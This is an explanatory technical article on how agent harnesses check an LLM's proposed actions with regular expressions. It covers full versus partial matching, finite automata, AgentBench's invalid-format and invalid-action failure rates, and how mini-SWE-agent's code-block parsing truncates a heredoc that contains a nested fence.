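# Checking an LLM agent's actions against regular expressions before they run

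## How an action is checked against a pattern before it runs

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop with an ordinary program, called the harness. The model only writes text. The harness finds the part of that text that stands for an action, such as a shell command or a click on a web page, executes the action, and returns the result to the model as text. Because every action is a string before it runs, the harness can first compare it with a formal description of the permitted actions and refuse any that don't match. The simplest such description is a regular expression, a pattern that defines a set of strings.

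A pattern check can refuse an acceptable action, which wastes a turn and sometimes makes the agent fail the task. It can also allow a mistaken or harmful action. A looser pattern refuses fewer good actions but allows more bad ones.

### The loop

One turn of an agent goes like this:

1. The model receives the task and the history so far, and writes some text.
2. The harness extracts an action from the text.
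3. The harness checks the action.
4. If the action passes, the harness executes it. If not, nothing runs.
5. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the history, and the next turn begins.

In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) write the checking step as a function that outputs either EXEC(a), which submits the action a to the environment, or BLOCK(m), which returns a message m to the model. The function's output is added to the history in both cases. The loop ends when the agent completes the task or uses up its budget of steps, or when the environment closes the episode.

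Many agents write their actions in a notation that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* gave a model a small interface to Wikipedia with three actions: `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a page, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing the string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task. Between actions the model wrote "thoughts", free text that had no effect outside the conversation. *WebArena* (2023), a set of test websites for agents, let the agent refer to parts of a page by number, so that `click [1582]` pressed the button that the page description listed as "[1582] Add to Cart". *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web tasks in five languages, still uses this form. Its agents have four actions (`goto`, `click`, `fill` and `stop`) over numbered links and forms, and take exactly one action per step.

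If the model writes its reasoning before an action, the harness needs an agreed way to find where the action starts so it can extract it, such as a marked line or a separate field. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a web agent that searches over many possible action sequences, has the model fill in separate fields for a thought, an action and a summary of the page. Only the action field needs to fit a pattern. From here on, the string being tested is whatever the harness has extracted.

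### Building a pattern for three actions

A toy agent might have three actions: `search[query]`, `click[number]` and `finish[answer]`. Its action grammar is the set of strings that the harness accepts as actions. One regular expression can describe this agent's whole grammar.

Start with `click`. In a regular expression most characters simply match themselves, so `click` matches the word "click". Square brackets are an exception because they have a special job, and a backslash in front turns them back into ordinary characters: `\[` and `\]`. Their special job is to define a set. `[0-9]` matches any one digit from 0 to 9, and a `+` after it means "one or more of these". Put together, that gives

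```
click\[[0-9]+\]
```

which fits `click[7]` and `click[12]` but not `click[]`, `click[-3]` or `click[the red one]`.

Python programmers often write `\d` instead of `[0-9]` for a digit, but `\d` matches more characters. The documentation of *re*, Python's standard regular expression module, defines `\d` on ordinary text as any Unicode decimal digit, in any script. Monjur and colleagues' Bengali websites display Bengali numerals, and a model reading such a page could plausibly write `click[১২]`. The pattern with `\d` matches that action, but the pattern with `[0-9]` doesn't. The right choice depends on whether the code that later looks up element 12 can read Bengali digits.

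A search query can contain almost anything, so its set is easier to define by exclusion. A caret at the start of a set reverses it: `[^\]\n]` matches any character except a closing bracket or a line break. The same piece serves for the answer in `finish`. A vertical bar means "or", and parentheses hold the alternatives together:

```
(search\[[^\]\n]+\]|click\[[0-9]+\]|finish\[[^\]\n]+\])
```

The harness rejects `search[what does a[0] mean]` because the pattern allows no closing bracket inside the query. This is a false positive, since the action is valid. Changing the pattern to `search\[.+\]` would allow any character between the outer brackets, but it would also accept `search[shoes] click[12]` as a single search for "shoes] click[12". A better pattern would accept inner brackets only in balanced pairs, but a regular expression in the strict sense can't do this for nesting of unlimited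 depth.

### Four outputs, and why the whole string has to fit

Python has three functions for testing a string against a pattern. `search` looks for a fitting stretch anywhere in the string, `match` looks for one at the beginning, and `fullmatch` requires that the whole string fit. With the three-action pattern above they give these results:

| Output | `search` | `match` | `fullmatch` |
|---|---|---|---|
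| `click[12]` | pass | pass | pass |
| `Click[12]` | fail | fail | fail |
| `I will click[12]` | pass | fail | fail |
| `click[12] if it is in stock` | pass | pass | fail |
| `click[9999]` | pass | pass | pass |

`Click[12]` fails every check because the matching is case-sensitive. This is overly strict, and a harness author could reasonably decide to ignore case.

`I will click[12]` is where the three functions part ways. A partial match finds `click[12]` inside the sentence and passes it, and in this instance that looks like a kindness to a model that forgot to leave out the preamble. But `I should not click[12] yet` passes the same partial test. So does `click[12] if it is in stock` under `match`, where the harness would drop the condition and click regardless. Nothing in a partial match depends on the rest of the string, and the rest of the string can reverse the meaning of the part that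 fits. For a check that stands directly in front of execution, only a full match will do. (A partial match is fine for the earlier job of extraction, as long as the model has agreed to mark its actions in some unmistakable way.)

The older way to demand a full match is anchoring. The symbol `^` matches only at the start of the string and `$` only at the end, so `^click\[[0-9]+\]$` should fit a string that is a click and nothing else. There are some traps, though:

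- In Python `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the string, so the anchored pattern accepts `click[12]` followed by a newline. `fullmatch` doesn't.
- The vertical bar binds more loosely than everything around it. If the author removes the parentheses from the three-action pattern and puts `^` at the front and `$` at the back, the caret applies only to `search` and the dollar only to `finish`. The `click` in the middle has no anchors at all, and `I will click[12]` passes again.
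- Some systems match partially unless the author adds anchors. JSON Schema, a common language for describing the arguments of tool calls, is one of them. A test file in the repositories of Go, Google's programming language, records the expected behaviour: the pattern `a+` accepts the string "xxaayy". JSON Schema's *Regular Expressions*, the official reference page, gives an example with both anchors in place, a telephone-number pattern that rejects a number followed by "ext. 532".

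### What a full match leaves open

The last row of the table is a different kind of problem. `click[9999]` is flawless as a string, and the page has no such element. To see what the pattern has settled and what it hasn't, it helps to split "is this action any good?" into four questions:

1. Is the text in the required form?
2. Is the action on the list of actions that the agent may use?
3. Is the action possible now?
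4. Is it what the user wants?

If the whole action matches the pattern, it has the right form. For the toy agent, a match also confirms that the tool is allowed, because the list of tools is short and fixed and the pattern includes all of them. `delete[12]` fails because `delete` isn't on the list. With hundreds of tools that are often added or removed, keeping their names in a regular expression gets unwieldy, and a table lookup is easier to maintain.

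A fixed pattern can't determine whether an action is currently possible, because its only input is the action string, and a string such as `click[12]` can be possible on one page and impossible on the next. In the shopping simulator *WebShop* (2022), an agent can search only from the search page and buy only from a product's page, so `search[red shoes]` can't work while the agent is looking at a pair of boots, even though it is a well-formed action from the approved list. Xu and colleagues' checking function takes the history and the current state of the environment as inputs, along with the action. Dihan and colleagues give other examples of impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button, filling in a read-only field or going back from the first page. Their harness checks most of these using the accessibility tree, a structured list of a page's elements that browsers build for screen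 readers. To check a web address, it opens the address in a second tab, checks whether the page loads, and closes the tab.

The harness can build some facts about the current page into the pattern by writing a new one every turn. If the page has fourteen links, the harness can generate `click\[([1-9]|1[0-4])\]`, and `click[9999]` then fails. The check still tests only a string, and all the information about the page comes from the program that wrote the pattern.

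An action can pass all these checks and still not do what the user wants. Suppose the user asked for black shoes and link 12 leads to a brown pair. `click[12]` is in the right form, on the list and possible, but it takes the agent to the wrong shoes. Even a report that the action succeeded is little evidence that it was what the user wanted. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a desktop harness in which a success mark means only that the harness carried out the action as asked. The harness takes a screenshot shortly afterwards, and the model judges from it whether the action had the intended effect.

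A harness can sometimes do a little of this judging in advance. The one Xu and colleagues built for WebShop touches on all four questions. It accepts only the syntax of `search` and `click`, and blocks tools that aren't on the list and clicks on targets that aren't visible. It also blocks `click[buy now]` while the page shows a colour or size that the task requires and the agent hasn't selected. This last rule is specific to one shop and concerns the user's wishes. It is possible because a shopping request states its requirements in words that a program can pick out.

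Xu and colleagues removed the whole checking layer and left the rest of the harness in place, using a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Relative to the full harness, accuracy fell by 6.6% on WebShop, by 1.0% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 61.7% on a set of airline customer-service tasks. The airline layer checks, for example, whether the flight has enough seats, whether the payments add up to the exact price, and whether a cancellation meets one of four permitted conditions. A pattern over the text of the action could not test any of these. The airline test set has only twenty tasks, so the size of the drop is rough, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that in domains with many rules the valuable checks are mostly the ones that read the state.

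### Why the check takes one pass

The pattern check does have the merit of being very cheap. Behind every regular expression, in the strict mathematical sense, stands a finite automaton: a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string once, one character at a time, and at the end either accepts or rejects it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, give the standard definition, which has five parts:

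- a finite set of states Q
- an alphabet Σ, the characters that may occur
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a character and gives the next state
- a start state q₀
- a set F of accepting states

Regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same sets of strings (Kleene's theorem, from the 1950s), and algorithms can convert either one into the other.

For the `click` part of the toy grammar, number the states from 0. The machine starts in state 0. Each letter of "click", if it arrives in the right order, moves the machine up by one, and the opening bracket takes it to state 6. A digit then takes it to state 7, where any further digit keeps it. A closing bracket moves it from 7 to 8, the only accepting state. Every other combination leads to a dead state that has no exit. Here is the machine reading `click[12]`:

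```
character:     c  l  i  c  k  [  1  2  ]
state:      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  7  8
```

The machine ends in state 8, so it accepts the string. `Click[12]` and `I will click[12]` both send it to the dead state at their first character. In `click[12] if it is in stock`, the machine reaches state 8, but the space that follows sends it to the dead state. The machine thus naturally tests for a full match, since it starts at the first character and accepts or rejects only after the last. `click[9999]` goes round the loop at state 7 two more times than `click[12]` and also ends in state 8.

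Each character costs one lookup in the table of transitions, so nine characters take nine lookups and a string twice as long takes twice the time. The machine never goes back, and it stores nothing except the number of its current state. For all three actions together, twenty-six states are enough. (With access to the model's token probabilities, a harness can even run the same automaton while the model is still writing, and rule out each next token that would break the pattern.)

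The guarantee holds only for regular-expression libraries that use an automaton, and not all of them do. Python's engine uses backtracking. Given the pattern `a*a` and the string "aaaa", it first matches `a*` to all four letters, finds nothing left for the final `a`, and goes back one letter. If a pattern is carelessly written, some strings can cause so much backtracking that the check takes exponential time, and an attacker who can influence the string could exploit this. The report's toy pattern is safe because its first letter determines which alternative applies, and none of its repeated character sets includes the bracket that must follow.

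### After a mismatch

When an action fails the check, the harness can stop, repair the text, ask the model for another action, or ask a person. Whichever it does, the rejection itself should change nothing in the environment, and the harness should report it to the model. If the harness silently ignores text it can't parse, the model may continue as though the action had run. Xu and colleagues, who sorted failed runs by cause, describe a typical one in which the agent writes its tool call as plain prose, the environment executes nothing, and the run continues until it uses up its step budget.

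Stopping is the right response when another attempt would be pointless or too expensive, and it's the fallback when the other responses have been exhausted.

Repair works best on mistakes that have only one plausible reading. Dihan and colleagues' harness changes `false` to `False` when the model has used the wrong capitalisation for Python. Xu and colleagues' WebShop harness changes a click that nearly names a visible target into a click on that target. In ALFWorld, they accept a close match between the model's text and a permitted action only if the verb is compatible, because the commands to open and close a drawer can differ by one word. Dihan and colleagues' harness also makes a riskier repair, keeping only the first action when the model writes several at once. If the model writes `click[3]` and then replaces it with `click[12]`, the harness will run `click[3]`. This is a silent failure,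 meaning that the action has the wrong effect but raises no error, and it's usually worse than a refusal.

In a re-request, the harness sends the model an error message and waits for a new action. Monjur and colleagues put the error message in the agent's next observation, whether the agent clicked a non-existent link or produced output outside the grammar. Dihan and colleagues allow the model five retries to produce a valid action before the harness drops that candidate. Their agent can often continue without it, because it drafts up to three candidate actions per step from differently worded prompts and can use any that pass. They also leave failed attempts out of the agent's recorded history, to keep it short and informative. Xu and colleagues instead append the block message to the history, where the model can see it on every later turn.

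An agent that asked a person about every typo would be too slow to be useful. Dihan and colleagues have the agent ask only for captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Asking also suits actions that pass every mechanical check but where a mistake would be serious, such as a large payment, because it may still be unclear whether the user wants them.

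## AgentBench: counting invalid formats and invalid actions

AgentBench was an early attempt to test language models as agents on many kinds of task at once. It kept separate counts of runs that failed because the model's text wasn't in the required form and runs that failed because the action, though well-formed, wasn't a permitted one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, put 27 models through eight environments:

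- Operating system: the agent runs shell commands on a Linux machine to answer a question or change something.
- Database: it queries or edits a MySQL database.
- Knowledge graph: it answers questions by calling seven query tools on Freebase, a large store of facts.
- Card game: it commands a team of four fish against a simple program.
- Lateral thinking puzzles: it works out the story behind a riddle by asking yes-or-no questions.
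- Household: it does chores in the text game ALFWorld.
- Web shopping: it buys a product in WebShop.
- Web browsing: it picks the next step on recorded web pages.

The models tested in AgentBench are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The benchmark is still useful because its appendices include the prompts and rules for each environment, and a reader can trace many of the failure rates to those rules.

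### Five ways for a run to end

Liu and colleagues sorted every run into one of five outcomes. A run was "completed" if it ended normally, whether or not the answer was right. It ended in "invalid format" if the model didn't follow the format instructions, and in "invalid action" if the format was right but the action was outside the permitted set or had wrong parameters. "Task limit exceeded" meant that the agent ran out of turns or kept repeating itself. "Context limit exceeded" meant that the history had outgrown the model's input window, which happened only to two older OpenAI models. The shares, in per cent, averaged over the models:

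| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
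| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

These figures come from the 27-model version. The conference paper, *AgentBench* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), covers 29 models, adding Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4. Its outcome table is identical to the earlier version's, so it presumably describes only the original 27.

On the operating-system tasks, three quarters of the runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%.

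Only the card game has a sizeable share of both invalid formats and invalid actions. Models that got the format wrong in more than half of their database runs probably also did so at least once in the household, though none of those errors are recorded there. The rules of the two environments explain most of this difference in recorded format errors.

### The database: one missing line ends the run

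To run a query, the model had to write the line `Action: Operation` and then a code block with one SQL statement on a single line. To finish, it had to write `Action: Answer` and then a list of final answers. It could explain its reasoning first, and the harness looked for the action in the rest of the text. According to the prompt, a response matching neither form would fail immediately, and the harness allowed no retry.

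GPT-4 made this error when a task asked it to change the capacity of a team called the Princeton Tigers to 45,000. It explained what an SQL `UPDATE` statement does, wrote out the general template with placeholders such as `table_name` and `column1`, listed the values that belonged in them, and ended with "Let's execute this operation." It never wrote the `Action` line or a usable statement. Liu and colleagues suspect that models revert to output habits from their training, and this answer does resemble an SQL tutorial.

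It was right not to execute this, because the template wouldn't have worked, but ending the run was harsh. In another run, Claude 2 had the chance to correct its mistakes. It left out the backticks that MySQL needs around names containing spaces. MySQL returned a syntax error, Claude 2 fixed the column name, MySQL returned a second error about the table name, and the third query worked. Each mistake inside the SQL used one turn, whereas the missing line above the SQL ended the first run.

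This also explains the 0.0% under invalid action. The harness didn't check the content of the SQL, and the agent received MySQL's error messages as ordinary results. The harness also didn't enforce every rule in the prompt. Claude 2 broke the one-line rule by spreading its queries over several lines, but they still reached the database.

### The household: the wrong cabinet

In the household task, the model received a list of available actions each turn and had to write `ACTION:` followed by one of them, with an optional `THOUGHT:` before it. The harness took the text after `ACTION:` as the action.

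GPT-4 was looking for a bar of soap. After searching every cabinet, both sinks and the toilet, it wrote `ACTION: Task failed. No soapbar found in the room.` The format was valid because the label was in place, but the action was not on the list. The game returned "Nothing happens." GPT-4 concluded that it had missed something, checked the countertop, found the soap there and finished the task. This error was about as harmless as a failed action can be, because it changed nothing, the game's response showed that it had failed, and GPT-4 had turns left to try something else.

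According to the appendix, the harness compared malformed text with every available action using BLEU, a machine-translation measure of shared words and phrases, and executed the most similar action. A format error therefore became a valid action, which would explain the 0.0% in the format column. This repair is risky because, unlike Xu and colleagues' rule, BLEU doesn't require the verbs to be compatible.

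A log of GPT-3.5-turbo on the same soap task suggests what can go wrong. The agent was standing at cabinet 1 and wrote `examine cabinet 2`. The reply was "The cabinet 1 is closed." The model apologised for the confusion, opened and closed cabinet 1, asked for cabinet 2 again, and got the same reply. It repeated this loop several times. Liu and colleagues present the log as a model losing track of its plan, and GPT-3.5-turbo is partly to blame, since it could have walked to cabinet 2 first, as GPT-4 did. But the reply described the wrong cabinet, most likely because `examine cabinet 2` wasn't available from where the agent stood and the harness substituted the nearest match. If so, the harness was applying its repair more widely than the appendix describes, and the agent had no way to tell that its action had been replaced.

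Invalid actions ended 64.1% of household runs. Liu and colleagues point to the many discrete options at each turn, as many models failed to produce one of them. They give the same explanation for web browsing, where invalid actions ended only 8.4% of runs. The answer format probably accounts for some of the gap, because the model chose a web element by its letter but had to reproduce a household command like `put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1`. GPT-4's household run continued after an invalid action, so one wasn't enough to end a run, but the appendix doesn't include the limit.

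### What a failure rate measures

A format-failure rate depends on the model, its instructions and the output checker. AgentBench varied all three between environments, so its table can't be used to rank the environments by how hard their formats are.

Some of the zeros result from how the tasks were designed. In the puzzles, the action was a question in plain English, so it had almost no format to get wrong. According to the web-shopping prompt, an invalid action would have no effect. Presumably, then, a click on a missing button used up a turn, and a run with many such clicks would be counted as exceeding the task limit.

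The card game was more lenient than the database, allowing five attempts at each move, but invalid format still ended 38.5% of its runs. Liu and colleagues blame the long instructions needed to explain the rules. The prompt also asked for the move in "JSON format" but gave an example with single quotes, which JSON doesn't allow, so a strict parser would reject a move that copied the example. It's unclear whether the benchmark's parser was that strict. The extra attempts may also have been less useful than they seem, because all the models ran at temperature 0, meaning they always picked the most probable next token. A new attempt would probably differ only if the harness had added something to the conversation.

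The model still matters a great deal. Commercial models ended 6.0% of runs with an invalid format and 4.6% with an invalid action, against 10.4% and 13.6% for open models. (The direction of this gap is more trustworthy than its size. A plain average of the format column above is 13.6%, which is higher than either group's figure, so the two tables must weight the environments differently.)

*It's Not the Capability* (2026) separates the causes better. It ran the same models under light, balanced and strict harnesses, with increasingly elaborate instructions. Under the balanced and strict harnesses, 25 of the 26 combined failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B were format violations. The models understood the tasks but kept adding explanations where the format didn't allow them, much as GPT-4 had done with its SQL lesson. In these tests, more instructions about process made a capable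 model less likely to produce a readable action.

The harness can also corrupt a correct action. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer, compared the actions models requested with the input applications received. One harness turned a request to scroll down into a scroll up. Another released the Ctrl key before a Ctrl-click and silently dropped every tool call after the first. An evaluator who looked only at the final result would have blamed the model for all of these errors.

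This doesn't mean that the harness usually matters more than the model. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), switching among twelve models in one harness changed the overall pass rate by 16.8 percentage points, while switching harnesses changed it by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. But these figures measure overall success, and the checker affects the format-failure rate much more directly.

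### Format failures since 2023

*AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version of AgentBench, with five of the environments (operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping) rebuilt so that the agent acts through tool calls instead of a custom text format for each task. The paper reports how runs ended for one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the database environment, 95.7% of its runs ended with a submitted answer and the other 4.3% hit the task limit, so none ended in a format error, previously the main failure in this task. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 53.3%, which is an average over 27 older models using a different interface. The model's success rate was 48.4%, so about half of the answers it submitted were wrong.

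Tool calls didn't solve the problem in the household environment. The same model completed 7% of its runs there and hit the task limit in 68%, with the remaining quarter ending in other ways. Zhang and colleagues report that it repeatedly attempted actions such as `look` without calling the required tool. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, needed a worked example before it could produce valid tool calls in this environment. Reinforcement learning on the five environments raised the 14B model's completed household runs to 92.6%, with the rest reaching the task limit. The scores of stronger models are another reason for caution about treating results as a measure of ability independent of the interface. GPT-5 succeeded in 65.4% of household runs in the new version, while the 2023 GPT-4 had succeeded in 78% in the old one, with a different prompt and a worked example.

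By 2026, format errors that end a run had become rare on some benchmarks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, scored 16 models on 555 tasks each. Only two of the 8,880 runs ended in a tool-call error with no other failure, both on hallucinated calls. The most common failure, affecting 54 to 157 tasks per model, was a mismatch between the agent's actions and the required ones. In *MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures, 76% of failures were omissions of a required step, most often a tool call. A pattern check can't catch these omissions because there is no action to test. Some format errors remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 crashed in fewer than 0.5% of attempts, but in 21% of its failures on cabin-safety tasks it had written ordinary prose and called no tool.

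Errors can also be common even when they ruin few runs. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, distinguishes missing tool calls, calls that the harness can't parse, and calls with an invalid tool or arguments. It also checks whether the model later returns to a valid format. With the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, 1,351 of 1,503 runs contained at least one format error, and all 1,351 later returned to a valid format. Under the 2023 database rule, those runs, about 90% of the total, would have ended at the first error. The study's fully trained model had format errors in 18 runs and also recovered each time.

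The labels also vary in meaning between benchmarks, so their rates often measure different things. In *ROSE* (2026), a test of turning visual judgements into clicks, "protocol/invalid" errors made up 57% and 55% of two Claude models' failed clicks. That category includes malformed text, invalid coordinates and clicks that don't match the submitted answer. AgentBench would have had to split these errors between its invalid-format and invalid-action columns or leave them out. Several other models in the same test mostly wrote valid actions but clicked the wrong cells.

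*STAGE-Claw* (2026) uses the same category name as AgentBench, "Invalid Format", and found it in 75.0% of failed runs, though a run can have several labels. The category covers wrong filenames, missing fields and reports without the required metadata. Many of these faults are in the files the agent produced. The command that wrote such a file may have been well-formed, in which case a check on the command's form would have let it through.

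## mini-SWE-agent: one pattern between the model and the shell

mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source coding agent whose only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. In its first version, the only check between the model's text and the shell was one regular expression.

The Princeton and Stanford team behind mini-SWE-agent had earlier built SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and SWE-agent, a larger agent with special commands for searching and editing files. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with these commands and 11.0% with a plain shell. Newer models manage without them. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues that rebuilds mini-SWE-agent in about 60 lines of Python, gives a score of up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a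 human-checked subset of 500 tasks. Because every action in mini-SWE-agent is a shell command, the harness doesn't need a list of tools and only has to find the command in the model's reply.

### Exactly one block

Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* reproduces the version 1 prompt. The model has to explain its reasoning and then write exactly one bash code block in Markdown, the notation that many models use for formatting. The block opens with a fence of three backticks followed by the word `bash`, and closes with another three backticks. One turn then goes like this:

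````
reply = ask_model(history)
add reply to history
blocks = find_all("```bash\n(.*?)\n```", reply)

if there is exactly one block:
    output = run_in_shell(that block)
    add output to history
else:
    add format error to history
````

This is a partial match, used for extraction, and no full match follows it.

The tutorial's error text amounts to "your output was malformed, please include exactly one action like this", with a sample block containing `ls -R`. The project's code also passes the list of blocks it found to the message template, so the message can include how many there were.

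In the pattern, `.*` matches any run of characters. The DOTALL setting lets the dot match line breaks too, so a command can span several lines. By default, `.*` is greedy and would match everything up to the last closing fence. The question mark makes it non-greedy, so the match ends at the first closing fence.

Suppose the model writes a block with `ls`, a sentence of explanation, and a second block with `pytest`. A greedy pattern would run to the last fence and return everything from `ls` to `pytest` as one command, including the explanation and the two fences in between. The harness would send all of it to the shell, and counting blocks would be useless because the pattern could never find a second one. The non-greedy pattern finds both blocks, so the harness refuses the reply.

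The refusal makes sense because the second command could be an addition to the first or a replacement for it. Even if it is an addition, the model wrote `pytest` before it had the output of `ls`. Running only the first block would risk the same silent failure as Dihan and colleagues' repair, which also keeps only the first of several actions.

Before adding the stricter rule, the tutorial presents its simplest version, which takes the first block if there are several and an empty string if there are none. An empty command succeeds and prints nothing, so a model that omitted the fence would get back an empty message with no sign that anything was wrong.

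The harness doesn't check what is inside the block, so a command that deletes the user's home directory would pass as easily as `ls`. The last of the prompt's examples of useful commands is `anything`. The prompt does require a single command per block, or several joined with `&&` or `||`, with a warning that replies that break the rules will be rejected. But in a run that Gulati prints, the model wrote a script to a file and then started it on a separate line, without joining the two commands, and the harness ran both without a problem. Any protection has to come from somewhere else, such as running the commands in a container, an isolated environment that mini-SWE-agent supports.

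### A README with a code block in it

To create a file, the prompt recommends a heredoc. This is a shell notation in which the lines after a command, up to a chosen end word such as `EOF`, become the command's input. Suppose the user wants a README file for a small app, and the model writes this:

````
```bash
cat <<'EOF' > README.md
# Weather app

To install, run:

```bash
npm install
```

Then open localhost:3000.
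EOF
```
````

This is a correct command, and the model has followed the instructions. The search goes as follows:

1. The match opens at the fence on the first line.
2. The next line that starts with three backticks is the one just above `npm install`. The match ends there, after the third backtick.
3. The search resumes at the word `bash` on that same line. The backticks in front of it already belong to the first match, so they can't open another one. The two fences that remain have no `bash` after them.
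4. The harness has found exactly one block, so it runs it.

What reaches the shell is this:

```
cat <<'EOF' > README.md
# Weather app

To install, run:
```

Bash doesn't treat the missing end word as an error. It prints a warning, writes the lines it has to the file and returns 0, the code for success. Dash, a simpler shell that Debian and Ubuntu use for many scripts, doesn't print the warning. The user has a README that breaks off at "To install, run:".

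A README with two bash examples would have been safer. The first match would still have ended too early, but the second example would have kept its fence intact and matched as a second block. The harness would have found two blocks and refused the reply without running anything.

A GitHub user, callmephilip (2025), ran into this kind of error in practice, reported it and submitted a fix. Kilian Lieret, one of the maintainers, agreed that it was a problem but defended the parser, arguing that a model given the required format should be able to work out what went wrong. It could write a placeholder such as `TRIPLEBACKTICKS` into the file, then replace it with real backticks in a second command. This would work because the backticks in the second command would be in the middle of a line, and the pattern only accepts a closing fence at the start of one. But the model has to detect the problem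 first, and in the README example it receives no format error, only a success code and perhaps a warning about a missing end word.

mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* lists the parsing of backtick blocks among the agent's limitations. The developers infer from the agent's high SWE-bench scores that none of these limitations matter in practice. The scores are reasonable evidence about fixing bugs in Python code, where few edits contain a Markdown fence, but much weaker evidence about writing documentation, which was callmephilip's concern.

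### Rarer delimiters

Lieret thought that a better solution might be a custom XML tag that would hardly ever occur outside the project's own code. Another user in the same discussion posted a pattern of this kind:

```
<mini_swe_agent_bash>\n(.*?)\n</mini_swe_agent_bash>
```

By November 2025 the maintainers had made the pattern configurable and added a configuration with a similar tag. Lieret expected this to solve the problem "in almost all cases".

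The project also changed the label on its backtick blocks. The tutorial uses `bash-action` instead of `bash`, and version 2 uses `mswea_bash_command`. That label also appears in EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a copy of the version 2 setup in another evaluation toolkit.

The new label doesn't stop the README command from being truncated, because only the opening fence carries it. The closing fence is still three backticks at the start of a line, so the match still ends just above `npm install`. The label also creates a problem for the README with two bash examples. Previously the harness would have refused to run it. Now the inner blocks lack the new label and no longer count, so the harness finds one block and runs the truncated command.

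The new label does prevent a different mistake. If the model quotes an ordinary bash block in its reasoning and then writes its action, the old pattern matches both blocks and the harness rejects a usable reply. With the new label, the pattern matches only the action.

The opening and closing XML tags are both rare, so the whole README gets through. Extraction can still fail when the agent works on mini-SWE-agent itself, for example on a test file with the closing tag at the start of a line. Any fixed closing string has this weakness if a command can contain arbitrary text. The heredoc has it too. If the README has a line containing only `EOF`, the shell stops writing the file there and tries to run the remaining lines as commands. The end-of-task signal has the same weakness. In version 1, a run ended when a command's output began with `COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`, so an agent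 that printed a file starting with that line would have ended its own run by accident.

### Retries, and what stays in the history

When the model's reply is in the wrong format, mini-SWE-agent's first version keeps both the reply and the error message in the history for the rest of the run. It has no separate limit on retries. Each failed attempt counts towards the overall limit on steps or cost, and the model can keep failing until it reaches that limit.

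SWE-agent's harness instead sent an error message and asked again until the model produced a valid reply, then removed all the error messages except the first, according to Yang and colleagues. The later code allows three attempts at a step by default, so the model gets two re-requests before the run ends. It builds the conversation for each retry as a temporary copy and adds only the successful reply to the lasting history, so the model doesn't see its failed attempts on later turns. *SWE agent DEEP DIVE*, a guide to the code, says that commands on a denylist and commands with invalid bash syntax also lead to re-requests.

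Removing failed attempts saves space and avoids showing the model examples of bad formatting. mini-SWE-agent keeps them, so the log of a run is the same as the conversation the model received, which the developers consider useful for debugging and for training models on the logs. The old error messages could also help the model follow the format. Neither project reports a test comparing the two designs.

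SWE-bench ran version 1 at temperature 0 for models that support this setting, so a retry without an error message would probably have repeated the mistake, as in AgentBench's card game.

### Tool calls as the default

Version 2 of mini-SWE-agent uses tool calls by default. The model can call one tool, `bash`, with one required text field, `command`. The harness checks that the reply contains a call, that the call names a known tool, and that its arguments parse as JSON and include a command. If any check fails, the model gets a format error, as before. The harness still doesn't restrict the command itself.

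The README no longer causes trouble, because the whole command is a JSON string, where backticks are ordinary characters. Line breaks are written as `\n` and quotation marks as `\"`. If the model omits the backslash before a quotation mark, the string ends too early, much as the bash block did. But the leftover text usually makes the JSON invalid, so the harness rejects the call instead of running part of the command. The `EOF` problem remains, because it arises in the shell.

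The model's provider, or the software that runs the model, now finds the tool call in the model's raw text before the harness receives the reply. A parsing mistake at that stage is outside mini-SWE-agent's control.

This mode drops the exactly-one rule. The prompt reproduced in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) requires "AT LEAST ONE" bash tool call, and *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) describes a turn as reasoning followed by a sequence of commands and a sequence of outputs. Several commands in one reply are less ambiguous than several code blocks, because the model has explicitly submitted each one as an action. But the model still writes the later commands before seeing the results of the earlier ones. If it sends an edit and a test run as two calls and the edit fails, the tests run on the old code. Joining the two commands with `&&` prevents this, because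 the shell then runs the second only if the first succeeds.

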